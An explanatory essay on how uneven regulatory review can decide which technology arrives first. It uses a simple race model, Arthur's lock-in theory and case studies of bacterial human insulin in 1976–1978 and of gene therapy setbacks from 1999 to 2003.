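# How Uneven Research Oversight Affects Which Technology Arrives First

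## How review burdens can change which technology arrives first

Governments, funders and universities review many kinds of research before allowing it. A doctor needs permission before giving a patient an experimental gene therapy, a utility needs a licence for a reactor, and a stem-cell laboratory may need both an ethics committee's approval and a funder that is allowed to pay for the work. The amount of review varies considerably, even between technologies that serve the same purpose. In the late 1970s, for example, American safety rules restricted teams that tried to make human insulin from the natural human gene but exempted a team that built the gene chemically, and the exempt team made human insulin first.

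The exempt method may have arrived first because of its exemption, but it may also have been easier to develop. The general question is when heavier review of one technology causes another to arrive first, and how anyone could tell.

### Terms

A *pathway* is one technical route to a goal, such as making insulin from a chemically built gene. A *rival pathway* is another route to the same or nearly the same goal that can replace the first for at least some users. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur similarly counted technologies as competing if adopting one tends to displace or preclude adopting the other.

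The *review burden* on a pathway is the delay, cost and uncertainty that permits, ethics review, funding conditions or safety rules add to it. It excludes time the work would take anyway. A drug trial, for example, would take years even without a regulator, because researchers would still have to find out whether the drug works. *Uneven oversight* is a difference in review burden between rival pathways, or between places working on the same pathway.

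*First arrival* means reaching a stated milestone first. The milestone could be a laboratory proof, a first patient, an approval or large-scale use, and the winner may depend on which milestone is used. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) illustrates this with mainframe computers. The University of Pennsylvania built what most people regard as the first working machine, the ENIAC. Remington-Rand made the first sale, in 1951. IBM entered in 1953 and was the first to dominate the market, by 1955.

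### Four ways a burden acts

The most obvious effect is delay. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026) cites a study that found the first medical device in a new category spends about a third longer in the American approval process than later devices in that category. The gap shrinks when regulators publish objective guidance, so some of it seems to come from uncertainty about what the regulator wants. Delay can also begin before a rule exists, because a company about to spend money it can't recover has good reason to wait until the rules are clear.

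A burden also raises the cost of the work, and the same rule can cost one pathway more than another. Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite a paper covering 61 countries on the effects of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. Firms with heavy exposure to European markets saw profits fall by 8% on average. Small technology companies did worse than that, while large providers of IT services showed no significant decline. If small companies are pursuing one pathway and giants the other, then a rule with identical wording for both is still uneven oversight in practice. (The wider literature on the GDPR is mixed, and some researchers see no consensus on whether the law has helped or harmed innovation.)

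Review burdens can also divert money and people to a rival technology. The best evidence comes from cancer research, where trials of treatments for late-stage cancer are shorter than trials of early-stage treatments or of prevention. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) found that private investment favors the shorter projects. They suggest that the reasons may be short-termism in firms and fixed patent terms, which leave less protected time on the market after a long trial. The study shows how investors respond when one route to a product takes longer than another, but it doesn't measure the effect of review burdens, because much of the difference in trial length comes from the disease and not from any regulator.

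Regulators sometimes intend a rule to divert research from one technology to another. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, notes that regulation of leaded petrol and ozone-depleting refrigerants encouraged both research into substitutes and their adoption.

Finally, researchers can change the work itself. They may redesign it so that the rule no longer covers it, or move it to another country, funder or institution where the burden is lighter (*relocation*). Either response can make a severe rule much weaker than it looks. A team that moves abroad six months into a ten-year ban loses six months, plus the cost of moving. But redesigning the work can also mean giving up the original goal. After the GDPR took effect, some firms turned from radically new products to incremental improvements, and some start-ups abandoned business models that needed a lot of data. If a pathway's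 milestone is the radical product, such changes are closer to abandoning the pathway than to delaying it.

### A simple race model

A simple model can help show how much difference a delay should make. Suppose two pathways lead to the same milestone, and each succeeds at a constant yearly rate, *a* for the pathway that will face restrictions and *b* for its rival. A rate of 0.2 means an average wait of five years, and a rate of 0.1 means ten. Economists have used this kind of model since work by Loury in 1979 and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz in 1980, which began the literature on patent races, according to *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024).

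With no restrictions, the chance that the first pathway wins is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates, a/(a+b). *Competing Exponentials* (2013), a recitation from an MIT OpenCourseWare probability course, explains this by merging the two streams of possible successes into one stream with rate a+b. The chance that the earliest success belongs to a given pathway is that pathway's share of the combined rate.

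Now let regulators halt the first pathway for *d* years and leave the rival alone. For the halted pathway to win, two things have to happen. The rival must fail to arrive during the halt, which has probability e^(−bd). After that the race begins afresh, because constant rates have no memory: a rival that has worked for three years without success is no closer than on its first day. So the halted pathway then has its old chance, a/(a+b). Multiplying the two gives

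chance of arriving first = e^(−bd) × a/(a+b)

| Situation | a | b | Halt in years | Chance that the restricted pathway arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 67% |
| Three-year halt | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 | 49% |
| No halt, rival's rate doubles | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| Three-year halt, rival's rate doubles | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 27% |
| Slow rival, no halt | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 | 95% |
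| Slow rival, three-year halt | 0.2 | 0.01 | 3 | 92% |

In the main example, the halt lowers the favourite's chance of arriving first from 67% to about 50%. If diversion doubles the rival's rate and there is no halt, the chance also falls to 50%, as it would under a cost burden that permanently halved *a*. When the halt and the diversion happen together, it falls to 27%.

*Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) describes a race in which a firm's rate of success rises with its investment but with diminishing returns, so doubling the rate takes at least twice the money and usually more.

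Review burdens matter most in close races. With *a* at 0.2, a three-year halt lowers a pathway's chance of arriving first by at most about 24 percentage points, and this largest loss occurs when the rival's rate is around 0.3. Against a slow rival, the same halt lowers the favourite's chance only from 95% to 92%. A halt would have to last about 64 years to make that race even, compared with a little under three years in the main example. If the rival is about to finish, the pathway has little chance of arriving first even without a halt.

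In the model, the order of arrival also depends more on how uneven oversight is than on how severe it is. If regulators halt both pathways for the same three years, the technology arrives three years later, but the favourite's chance of arriving first returns to its original 67%.

These results depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that each team's rate is constant. Real projects accumulate progress, so a team is more likely to finish soon when it is near the end of a long job than when it has just begun. At the opposite extreme, both teams follow fixed schedules, with one due to finish in four years and the other in six. Halting the faster team for one year then doesn't change the winner, while halting it for three years does. Most real races presumably fall somewhere between constant rates and fixed schedules, so a historian needs to know how far along each team was when the restriction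 began.

The other assumption is that the halted team makes no progress during the halt. Often it can still do permitted experiments, build equipment or prepare the next step. If it works at half its normal rate for the three years, its chance of being first in the main example is 59%. The halt then lowers its chance by 8 percentage points, compared with a 17-point reduction from a full stop.

The model also treats the two pathways as independent, but each side watches the other. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes later work in which firms are most willing to increase their effort when the race is close. In another model it discusses, one firm's early success helps its opponent by signalling that the problem is not too hard. A halted team can therefore gain something from a rival's progress if the two pathways have enough in common.

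### When being first lasts

If a review burden changes which technology arrives first, whether that matters depends largely on what happens afterwards. *Lock-in* occurs when an early lead keeps growing because use makes a technology cheaper or better. The best-known model of it is in Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

In the model, people replace an outdated machine one at a time, in random order, and each permanently chooses technology A or technology B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. But each technology's payoff also rises with the number of people already using it, because experience from use improves the design. Each person chooses the technology with the higher payoff when their turn comes.

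At first people choose the technology they naturally prefer, and A's lead over B is equally likely to rise or fall with each new user. Eventually one technology gets so far ahead that even people who would naturally prefer the other do better by joining the majority. This happens when the lead reaches the strength of the natural preference divided by the benefit that each earlier user adds. From then on every newcomer chooses the leading technology, and its lead keeps growing.

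Suppose, for illustration, that getting the technology they naturally prefer is worth ten units to each user, and that each earlier user of a technology adds one unit to its value. The market then locks in once either technology is eleven users ahead. If both start with no users, each has an even chance of taking the whole market. If A goes on sale first and gains five users before B arrives, A's chance rises to 16/22, or 73%. If A gains eleven, B attracts no users, even if it would have improved faster with use and served everybody better in the long run.

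An early lead matters much less when the benefits of a technology don't grow with use. If payoffs stay constant, people keep following their tastes, and a head start of five users becomes negligible among the thousands who come later. If payoffs fall with use, as when hydroelectric power runs out of good dam sites, newcomers tend to choose whichever technology is behind. In both cases the market ends up close to an even split, whatever happened at the start. In the 1983 paper, Arthur concluded that, for policy, timing is all-important under increasing returns but matters little under diminishing ones. Under increasing returns, a small subsidy can tilt the outcome at the outset but has no effect after lock-in.

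The light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant, is the standard example of lock-in from nuclear engineering. Cowan (1990) traces its dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted and developed the design for submarines. By the time other reactor types were ready for the civilian market, light water was entrenched, although many considered it inferior. Its head start came from a military customer, but lock-in magnifies an early lead whatever its source, so finding lock-in does not show that uneven oversight caused it.

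Arthur's model leaves out several things that would make it less likely for one technology to take over the market. Its users cannot wait for a better option, and nobody owns the technologies, so nobody can cut prices to help one catch up. If the gains from use level off, both technologies can survive. Similarly, Arthur expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market because their costs eventually rise with use.

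An early leader may also gain a better safety record. In Gans's model, people find out whether a technology is harmful mainly by using it. If everyone uses A for a period and no harm appears, the estimated risk of A falls to zero, while the estimated risk of the unused B stays the same. Regulators would probably then be less strict with A, which would make oversight even more uneven, though Gans does not model that step. Wide use can also reveal that A is harmful, which leaves society with a known harm and an undeveloped alternative.

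Without such a mechanism, arriving first may be worth very little. Golder and Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that almost half of market pioneers failed. The companies that led these markets in their early years had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. Earlier research had made pioneers look much more successful, partly because its main databases left out companies that had not survived. Because the study compares brands, it can't settle what happens when whole technologies compete. Still, several of the disadvantages it reviews should also apply to pioneering technologies: latecomers can copy at lower cost, technology shifts, and customers' needs become clear only after they have tried the first version.

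In some cases, a head start can help a company without deciding who wins. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models leading AI companies competing for commercial leadership in a market where customers can switch to a later product. A company one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level. Gan fitted the value of a head start to an assumed scenario, so the 55% figure is illustrative rather than measured.

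The order in which technologies arrive can also matter without lock-in, if one technology protects against another. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, imagines a case in which faster biological research gives terrorists engineered viruses before there are defences against them, which AI might have provided. Many people could die even if the gap lasted only a few years. This is the reasoning behind differential technology development, the proposal to speed up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones.

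### Five questions for each case

The race model suggests that when a pathway faced heavier review and lost, as history often shows, the loss is weak evidence that the review decided the race. In the main example, the restricted pathway loses 51% of the time with a three-year halt and 33% of the time without one. So if it loses after the halt, there is about a two in three chance that it would have lost anyway. If the halt also doubles the rival's rate, that chance falls to a little under one in two.

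Nobody can observe what would have happened if the review burden had been equal, but the answers to five questions narrow down this counterfactual.

1. Were the pathways real substitutes? If few users of one would have accepted the other, there was no race for a burden to decide.

2. How large was the difference in burden? Only the difference counts, and it has to be set against the pace of the rival. A three-year delay is long if the rival expects to finish in five years and short if it expects to need fifty. Uncertainty about the rules belongs in the estimate as well as the official waiting time.

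3. What did the restricted researchers do? They may have waited, carried on with the permitted parts of the work, redesigned it, relocated or given up. Their behaviour tells us how much of the burden on paper became a delay in fact. Movement of staff and money to the rival is a separate effect, and in the model it can matter as much as the halt.

4. Who arrived first, and at what? The milestone should be the one that bears on the claim. A first laboratory proof says little about a claim concerning patients or markets, and if the lead soon vanished then the burden changed a date and not much else.

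5. What else could explain the outcome? The winner may have had the easier technical problem, more money, better people or a large early customer like the US Navy. Comparisons between countries need particular care. Critics of European regulation often point out that the United States has produced more of the largest technology companies, but Vinals Musquera and Brennen note that Europe also has smaller venture-capital markets and a patchwork of national legal systems, either of which could hold a start-up back under identical rules.

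## Human insulin, 1976–1978: an exempt method against a restricted one

Until the early 1980s, people with diabetes injected insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. Eli Lilly, the main American producer, needed about 8,000 pounds of glands for each pound of insulin, according to Genentech, a start-up that was trying to make insulin with bacteria instead. The UCSF biochemist Herbert Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech in 1976. It had no laboratory at first, so it paid Boyer's university laboratory and two scientists at City of Hope, a medical centre near Los Angeles, to do its research.

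Genentech produced the first human insulin from bacteria, the milestone used here, in August 1978. Two university teams were also working on the insulin gene, one led by Walter Gilbert at Harvard and the other by William Rutter and Howard Goodman at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

### Copying the gene and building it

To make insulin, a bacterium needs DNA that encodes the hormone's 51 amino acids. The university teams copied the natural sequence by a method called *cDNA cloning*. A pancreas cell making insulin first transcribes the gene into messenger RNA. Researchers extract this RNA from pancreas tissue and use an enzyme, reverse transcriptase, to make a DNA copy of it. They splice the copy into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*. Then they search for a colony that carries the insulin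 gene. Getting the bacteria to read the gene and make the protein, which is called expression, is a further step.

Genentech's method, *chemical synthesis*, needs no human tissue. Biochemists had worked out the order of insulin's amino acids in the 1950s, and the genetic code shows which DNA letters will produce them. Keiichi Itakura, an organic chemist at City of Hope, linked those letters together using chemicals that anyone could buy. He saved time by keeping a stock of ready-made three-letter units, each encoding one amino acid. The team built a separate gene for each of insulin's two chains and put the genes into separate bacteria. Each chain came out attached to a large bacterial protein, so Itakura's colleague Arthur Riggs designed a link between chain and protein that a chemical could cut. The team then purified the chains and joined them.

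The two methods also differed in scientific value, since only a copy of the natural message could help explain how cells control their genes. Rutter later called gene synthesis "a chemical challenge, not a biological challenge".

### The moratorium and the rules of 1976

In July 1974 a committee of leading American biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, fearing that bacteria carrying foreign genes might escape and cause disease. Interim rules from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, replaced this voluntary moratorium in February 1975, and full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for a national bioethics commission, found no known violation of the moratorium.

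The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment. P1 was ordinary good laboratory practice, P2 and P3 added safety cabinets and other barriers, and P4 required an isolated, specially built facility. A second scale, EK1 to EK3, graded how unlikely the bacteria and plasmids were to survive outside the laboratory. Singer (1977) set out which combinations of the two scales applied in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*.

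| DNA put into *E. coli* | Containment required |
|---|---|
| From rat tissue | P3 with EK2 |
| From adult human tissue | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| From human embryonic tissue | P3 with EK2 |
| Human cDNA, at least 99% pure and free of harmful genes | P3 with EK2 |
| Chemically built gene | Not covered, according to Stern |

Nobody had yet produced a certified EK3 system, so working with DNA from adult human tissue in practice required a P4 laboratory, and few existed. NIH was stricter with primate tissue because it might carry viruses that could infect people. It was also stricter with mixtures of fragments, including impure cDNA, because they were more likely than a single purified gene to contain something unknown and harmful. The exceptions for embryonic tissue and pure cDNA evidently didn't help the insulin teams, since both looked for places that would let them work with human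 material.

The main source for the synthetic exemption is the economist Scott Stern's *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995), which reports that the rules did not cover cloning with synthetic material and that Genentech's researchers needed only minimal precautions. The guidelines, reprinted in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), define recombinant DNA as different segments of DNA joined outside a cell and able to replicate inside one. The exemption is a little surprising because a synthetic gene in a plasmid seems to fit that definition. But the containment levels for work in *E. coli* depended on which organism the foreign DNA came from, and a synthetic gene did not come from an organism.

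Safety partly justified the difference in treatment, because a synthesized gene can't bring a stray virus with it. Both methods raised the other worry about primate DNA, which was that a human gene might do harm if an escaped bacterium carried it into people.

Genentech also had private money, and according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the original guidelines bound only research that NIH supported. Private funding probably mattered less than the exemption for synthetic DNA. Cook-Deegan found that privately funded scientists generally followed the rules voluntarily, and both university teams still went abroad for their human insulin experiments after companies had agreed to pay for the work.

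### From rat insulin to human insulin

UCSF made the first advance, with rat DNA. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher in Goodman's laboratory, wanted to clone the rat insulin gene in pBR322, a new plasmid from Boyer's laboratory that made the work much easier. NIH's advisory committee had to approve each new plasmid, and the NIH director then had to certify it. The committee provisionally approved pBR322 in mid-January. Boyer phoned the news to his laboratory, and a colleague there told Ullrich, who apparently took the approval as permission to start.

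By 2 March Ullrich had cloned the insulin gene in the plasmid pBR322, which the NIH director had still not certified. Rutter discussed the matter with a senior NIH official, and on 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He cloned the gene again in another plasmid, pMB9, after NIH certified that one on 18 April, and UCSF announced the result on 23 May. Cook-Deegan judged pMB9 both technically inferior to and less safe than pBR322, which NIH certified in July.

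The certification rule delayed UCSF's announcement by less than twelve weeks after the first success, and Harvard did not overtake UCSF in that time. Rutter later testified that his scientists had also held back work earlier while waiting for a better plasmid. The breach of the rule became public that September, prompted Senate hearings, and was still an issue in a patent suit between the university and Lilly about twenty years later.

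Genentech meanwhile practised on a simpler hormone, somatostatin, which has only 14 amino acids. Riggs and Itakura had asked NIH to fund the project, but NIH had refused because it saw too little practical use in it. With Genentech's money, the team had bacteria making somatostatin by August 1977. It was the first human protein anyone had produced in bacteria.

The Harvard team made slower progress that year. Gilbert had given the expression problem to a graduate student, whose approach did not work, and at the end of 1977 he gave it to a more experienced researcher, Lydia Villa-Komaroff. Within six months of drawing up a new plan, the team had bacteria that made and secreted rat insulin. Biogen, another new biotechnology company, then agreed to fund an attempt to make human insulin.

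The Harvard team needed a P4 laboratory to repeat with human material what had worked with the rat gene. Gilbert, Villa-Komaroff and two colleagues used Biogen's connections to secure a month at Porton Down, a military research centre in England. Their source material had become contaminated while they prepared for the journey, but they discovered this only after a good deal of work, when too little of the month remained to start again.

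Ullrich's attempt failed in a similar way. UCSF completed a funding agreement with Lilly in August 1978, and he went to a Lilly site in France, where the containment rules were slightly looser. Some of his materials became contaminated on the way.

Genentech could use ordinary laboratories. It had leased a warehouse in South San Francisco and hired two full-time scientists, David Goeddel and Dennis Kleid. The new laboratory wasn't ready in time, so they commuted to City of Hope, where they kept the experiment running around the clock. There the team joined the two chains into human insulin. Stern and Lilly date this to 24 August 1978, while Genentech dates it to 21 August. The Lilly scientists Chance and Frank report in *Research, Development, Production, and Safety of Biosynthetic Human Insulin* that the first sample weighed about 20 billionths of a gram and that Lilly agreed to commercialize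 the insulin on 25 August.

### How much the exemption explains

The exemption clearly saved Genentech trouble, but it decided the race only if the restrictions held back a rival team that would otherwise have finished by late August 1978.

UCSF was probably not such a team. Ullrich spent that summer on rat genes, and his funding for human insulin arrived the month Genentech finished. Stern concludes that Ullrich would have been too late even if the work in France had gone well.

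The rules may have kept UCSF working on rats. Ullrich had the rat gene more than a year before Genentech had human insulin, and the human gene was an obvious next target. Stern argues instead that the university scientists were studying how genes work, for which rat DNA served nearly as well, and that they turned to human insulin only when companies offered money for it. He relies partly on interviews from 1993, in which Rutter readily described an intense scientific race with Gilbert but denied that there had been a commercial one. Coming second may have affected how Rutter remembered it. Stern also reports that the university teams sought company money partly to gain access to laboratories where they could use human material, so by 1978, at least, the rules were keeping them from something they wanted to do.

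Harvard is the better candidate. Its method had just worked with rat insulin, and Stern accepts that it might have produced human insulin at roughly the same time as Genentech if the work at Porton Down had succeeded. If P3 containment had been enough, the team could have started sooner, without having to arrange a month in England, and would have avoided the journey that led to the contamination. It could also have tried again the following week if something had gone wrong, whereas moving the work to England left it with only one attempt.

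Even so, nearly everything would have had to go right for Harvard to finish first, because only a few weeks or months separated its rat insulin from Genentech's human insulin. Harvard had lost at least as much time to the failed approach of 1977, which the P4 requirement did not cause. The lab was then trying to make rat insulin, which needed only P3, but the student had to work with the gene for globin, a blood protein, because a colleague could not yet supply the rat insulin gene. Harvard had also faced a local moratorium, which the Cambridge city council lifted early in 1977, but Stern does not count it among the causes of the delay. Without the P4 requirement, Genentech would most likely still have won narrowly.

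Genentech's lead was also larger if the milestone is a sellable product. Harvard had not designed its bacteria for high yields and had no reliable way to harvest the insulin. Genentech had the link that Riggs designed for this purpose, and its survival depended on the result. Stern's main explanation is this narrow focus. The university laboratories also had students to train and biological questions to answer.

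However, avoiding regulation was part of the strategy that Stern attributes to Genentech, so the company's focus on the product and its exemption from the rules are not fully separate causes. A company that cares only about the product can choose whichever method the rules restrict least. But the rules didn't create the method. Drawing on a suggestion from Gilbert, Itakura, Riggs and Boyer had already put a short synthetic piece of DNA into bacteria before Genentech funded any of the work. Itakura's improvements had also cut the time needed to build a gene from years to weeks. He recalled that by the time the team reached insulin, "DNA synthesis was not the risky part."

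The earlier moratorium may have helped synthesis a little. Stern notes that methods for building and reading DNA advanced considerably while gene splicing was paused. The best-known result was an artificial gene that Har Gobind Khorana of MIT announced in 1976. But that project had taken nine years, having begun long before the moratorium, and the advances in reading DNA also helped the cDNA teams.

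If NIH had treated a synthetic human gene like any other human DNA, both methods would have faced heavy rules. Genentech could still have made the DNA at City of Hope, but it would have needed a P4 laboratory for months of cloning, and it had only twelve employees. Harvard and UCSF got access to P4 laboratories abroad through Biogen and Lilly. Under these rules human insulin would almost certainly have come later, and it is much harder to say who would have made it. The exemption therefore did more to bring the date forward than a comparison with light rules for both methods suggests.

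### What the rules stopped

The rules kept human cDNA work out of ordinary American laboratories but left most cDNA research possible. Cook-Deegan counts only two known violations among federally funded researchers, Ullrich's and a deliberate one in 1980 by a Los Angeles physician who treated patients abroad. He credits this record largely to rules that changed as knowledge grew, and thinks heavier or less flexible rules would have led to more violations. He also believes the rules distorted competition between laboratories, which were competing day by day while the advisory committee met quarterly.

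Genentech's exemption didn't cover larger-scale production. Chance and Frank report that early fermentations could not exceed 10 litres, so making even a few milligrams of insulin took many separate batches. Lilly received permission for 150 litres in October 1979, more than a year after the first success. Genentech spent much of that year raising the bacteria's output, so the limit was probably responsible for only part of the delay. British, German and American regulators approved the product, Humulin, between August and October 1982.

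cDNA cloning did not lose ground for long. UCSF's techniques from 1977 quickly became a standard guide for other laboratories, and by the early 1980s inserting an animal gene into bacteria was routine. NIH relaxed its guidelines at the start of 1979, and before the end of that year researchers had isolated and sequenced the natural human insulin gene. Genentech itself hired Ullrich and another UCSF gene cloner, Peter Seeburg, soon after its success.

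In 1986 Lilly stopped making the two chains separately and switched to proinsulin, the single longer protein from which the body makes insulin, because this took fewer steps. Proinsulin is closer to what a cDNA copy of the natural messenger RNA encodes, although chemists can also build a gene for it.

The companies kept their early lead much longer. In 1981 Biogen signed a contract with Novo, the world's second-largest insulin maker, to develop another way of making human insulin, but the work was only partly successful. By the mid-1990s Humulin accounted for over 60% of American insulin sales.

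## Gene therapy: the setbacks of 1999 to 2003 and the move of early trials to China

American officials wrote the insulin rules before gene splicing had harmed anyone. In gene therapy, officials in several countries tightened control after one patient died and others developed leukaemia. The effect of their decisions is hard to isolate, because the death and the leukaemia cases also frightened investors and showed scientists that their methods were unsafe.

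Gene therapy puts genetic material into a patient's cells, usually to supply a working copy of a gene. Doctors in the United States treated the first patients in 1989 and 1990, but China was the first country to approve a gene therapy, in 2003.

### Two vectors and two kinds of harm

DNA does not easily enter cells by itself, so most trials have used a *viral vector*. To make one, researchers remove genes that cause disease from a virus and add the gene they want to deliver. Doctors can then inject the vector into the patient (*in vivo* therapy), or remove some of the patient's cells, treat them with the vector and put them back (*ex vivo* therapy).

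*Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004* (Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues, 2004) found that 28% of trials up to January 2004 had used retroviruses and 26% adenoviruses. A retrovirus inserts its genes into the chromosomes of the cell it infects, so the new gene passes to all the cell's descendants. That suits blood stem cells, which keep dividing, but nobody could control where in the chromosomes the gene would be inserted. Adenoviruses, which cause colds, provoke a strong immune response, and the gene they deliver soon stops working.

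Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, in which ammonia builds up in the blood. Diet and medication mostly controlled it. On 13 September 1999, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania infused an adenovirus carrying a working OTC gene into the artery that supplies the liver. Gelsinger was one of two participants given the highest dose. A severe immune reaction began within hours, and he died of organ failure four days later.

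James Wilson's laboratory had developed the therapy. According to Scientific American's *The Quest to Overcome Gene Therapy’s Failures*, Wilson and his colleagues came to suspect that antibodies from an earlier adenovirus infection had amplified Gelsinger's reaction. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that two rhesus monkeys had died of similar liver damage in earlier tests. The researchers had not told Gelsinger about the monkeys or about side effects in earlier patients, as the history-of-science magazine Distillations reports, and Wilson had a stake in the company that owned the technology.

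The leukaemias came from the other common vector, the retrovirus. Children with SCID-X1, nearly all of them boys, are born without a working immune system because of a fault in one gene. Without treatment they usually die within a year. A bone marrow transplant from a matched donor can cure them, but only about a quarter find a match. Teams in France and England took stem cells from the children's own marrow, used a retrovirus to insert a working gene, and returned the cells. Most of the children began to make immune cells, and the first French results, in 2000, were the field's first clear success.

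Five of the 20 children in the two trials then developed leukaemia, and one died. In the first French cases, the virus had inserted itself next to LMO2, a gene that can cause cancer when it is too active, and switched it on. Researchers had known of this risk in theory, but Marina Cavazzana, who wrote the protocol for the French trial, told Scientific American that the animal tests had failed to predict it.

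### What the regulators did

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent two months inspecting the Penn trial. On 21 January 2000 it suspended all eight trials at Wilson's institute, as Halim reported at the time in *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*. The agency found "numerous serious deficiencies" in how the institute had monitored the study, according to the Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*. The institute admitted some lapses but denied that they had caused the death. The FDA later barred Wilson from running human trials for at least five years, and the university eventually closed the programme.

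Reporting problems extended beyond Penn. In November 1999 the *Washington Post* documented six deaths in other gene therapy trials that researchers had not reported, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* (Saraswat, Soni and colleagues, 2009). In March 2000 the FDA and NIH announced two monitoring programmes. One required trial sponsors to submit plans for supervising their trials, and the other set up regular meetings for researchers to share safety data.

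The broadest halt came on 14 January 2003, when the FDA suspended 27 American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells after a second French child had fallen ill. In *Gene Therapy Trials Halted*, Pollack (2003) described it as the largest such action in the field, affecting several hundred patients. An FDA official told Pollack that the agency saw "no evidence that the subjects in these 27 trials are actually at risk". Under the agency's notice (FDA, 2003), some patients could continue treatment if their doctors took extra precautions.

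About six weeks later, an advisory panel recommended letting the 27 trials resume if researchers told participants about the new risk and monitored them for leukaemia. California Healthline's *FDA Panel Recommends ‘Severely Restricted’ Participation in Gene Therapy Trials* reports that the panel was much stricter about two planned trials for SCID-X1 itself, which it wanted to limit to patients with no other option. The FDA eased the halt in April.

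Germany decided case by case. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2003), which regulates gene therapies there, had no objection in principle to a retroviral treatment for arthritic joints, but kept a blood stem cell trial on hold until scientists could assess the leukaemia risk better.

### How deep the slump was

The best record of the slump is *The Journal of Gene Medicine*'s worldwide database of trials. Edelstein and colleagues published its yearly figures up to 2003. *Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017) uses a later edition that runs to 2015. The paper gives exact figures only for the peaks, but its totals allow a rough average for most of the years between them.

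| Year | Trials started, as counted in January 2004 | Trials started, as counted later |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 51 | |
| 1997 | 79 | |
| 1998 | 64 | |
| 1999 | 113 | 117 |
| 2000 | 94 | |
| 2001 | 96 | |
| 2002 | 76 | |
| 2003 | 53 | 81 |
| 2004–2011, average per year | | 112 at most |
| 2008 | | 120 |
| 2012–2014, average per year | | 119 |
| 2015 | | 163 |

The number of new trials did not pass its 1999 level until 2008, and it fell again between 2009 and 2012. New trials fell by more than half between 1999 and 2003 according to the 2004 figures, but by about 31% according to later ones. The 2004 figures overstated the fall because the database's compilers had not yet heard of many recent trials. The average for 2004 to 2011 is an upper limit because it includes some older trials that entered the database late.

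The number of new gene therapy trials worldwide fell from 113 to 94 in 2000, but Clinica's *GTAC (Gene Therapy Advisory Committee) reports state of UK gene therapy R&D* records a threefold increase in British trials that year. Britain had only 72 trials in total since 1992, so a handful of extra studies would have made a large difference.

Trial counts also obscure differences in disease and pace. Two-thirds of these trials were for cancer, while the worst problems were in inherited disease. A trial that treats fifty patients in a year counts the same as one that treats patients one at a time.

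### Regulation, money or bad vectors

According to Biopolitical Times' *Twenty Years Later, What Have We Learned from Jesse Gelsinger’s Death?* (2019), many accounts lament that Gelsinger's death set gene therapy back ten years. In Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures*, Guangping Gao, who was working on vectors at Penn when Gelsinger died, describes a "five-to-10-year dark age". Regulation, lost money and unsafe vectors could each have caused the slowdown.

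The formal halts were too short and too narrow to explain a slump of that length. One covered a single institute, and the other covered 27 trials for about three months. In the race model's main example, a three-month halt lowers the favourite's chance of arriving first only from 67% to 65%.

Some of the slower restrictions mattered more. A Milan team testing a retroviral treatment for ADA-SCID, a related immune disease, was allowed to enrol only one patient at a time. Its leader, Maria Grazia Roncarolo, told Science News that the first 14 patients took eight years as a result. Not all of that time counts as review burden, because the SCID-X1 leukaemias took years to appear and a careful team would have wanted some gap between patients even without a regulator.

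Funding fell across much more of the field than the halts covered. In *Progress and setbacks*, Kapoor and Klueter (2020) used patents to compare research effort in gene therapy and monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made versions of the proteins the immune system uses to recognise its targets. In both, effort rose gradually during periods of progress and fell sharply after setbacks. Companies cut back more than public laboratories, although for biotechnology start-ups this was true only in gene therapy. Publicly listed companies cut back more than privately financed ones. Merck and Pfizer shrank or sold their gene therapy units.

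Listed and private companies answered to the same regulators, so stricter rules can't easily explain why one kind retreated further than the other. Around 1990, 15 of the 16 leading antibody candidates failed in the clinic, mostly because they did not work well enough, and companies retreated from antibodies too. Evidently, investors can leave a field even when no regulator has halted a whole class of trials.

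A Penn official later told BioPharma Dive that by 2007 there was "almost nothing happening" in industry, and universities were doing most of the research. Foundations started by the parents of sick children kept some laboratories open.

However, investors had good reason to leave, which makes the vectors look like the main cause of the setbacks. Science News reports that researchers treated almost 4,000 patients in some 500 trials during the 1990s with virtually no success. The therapies that did work, in the SCID-X1 trials, gave a quarter of the children leukaemia. Cavazzana says that she stopped the French trial herself and went back to the laboratory to find out what had gone wrong. Wilson's group also turned from treating patients to basic research on delivery. Both groups would have had to solve the same problem even without an official halt.

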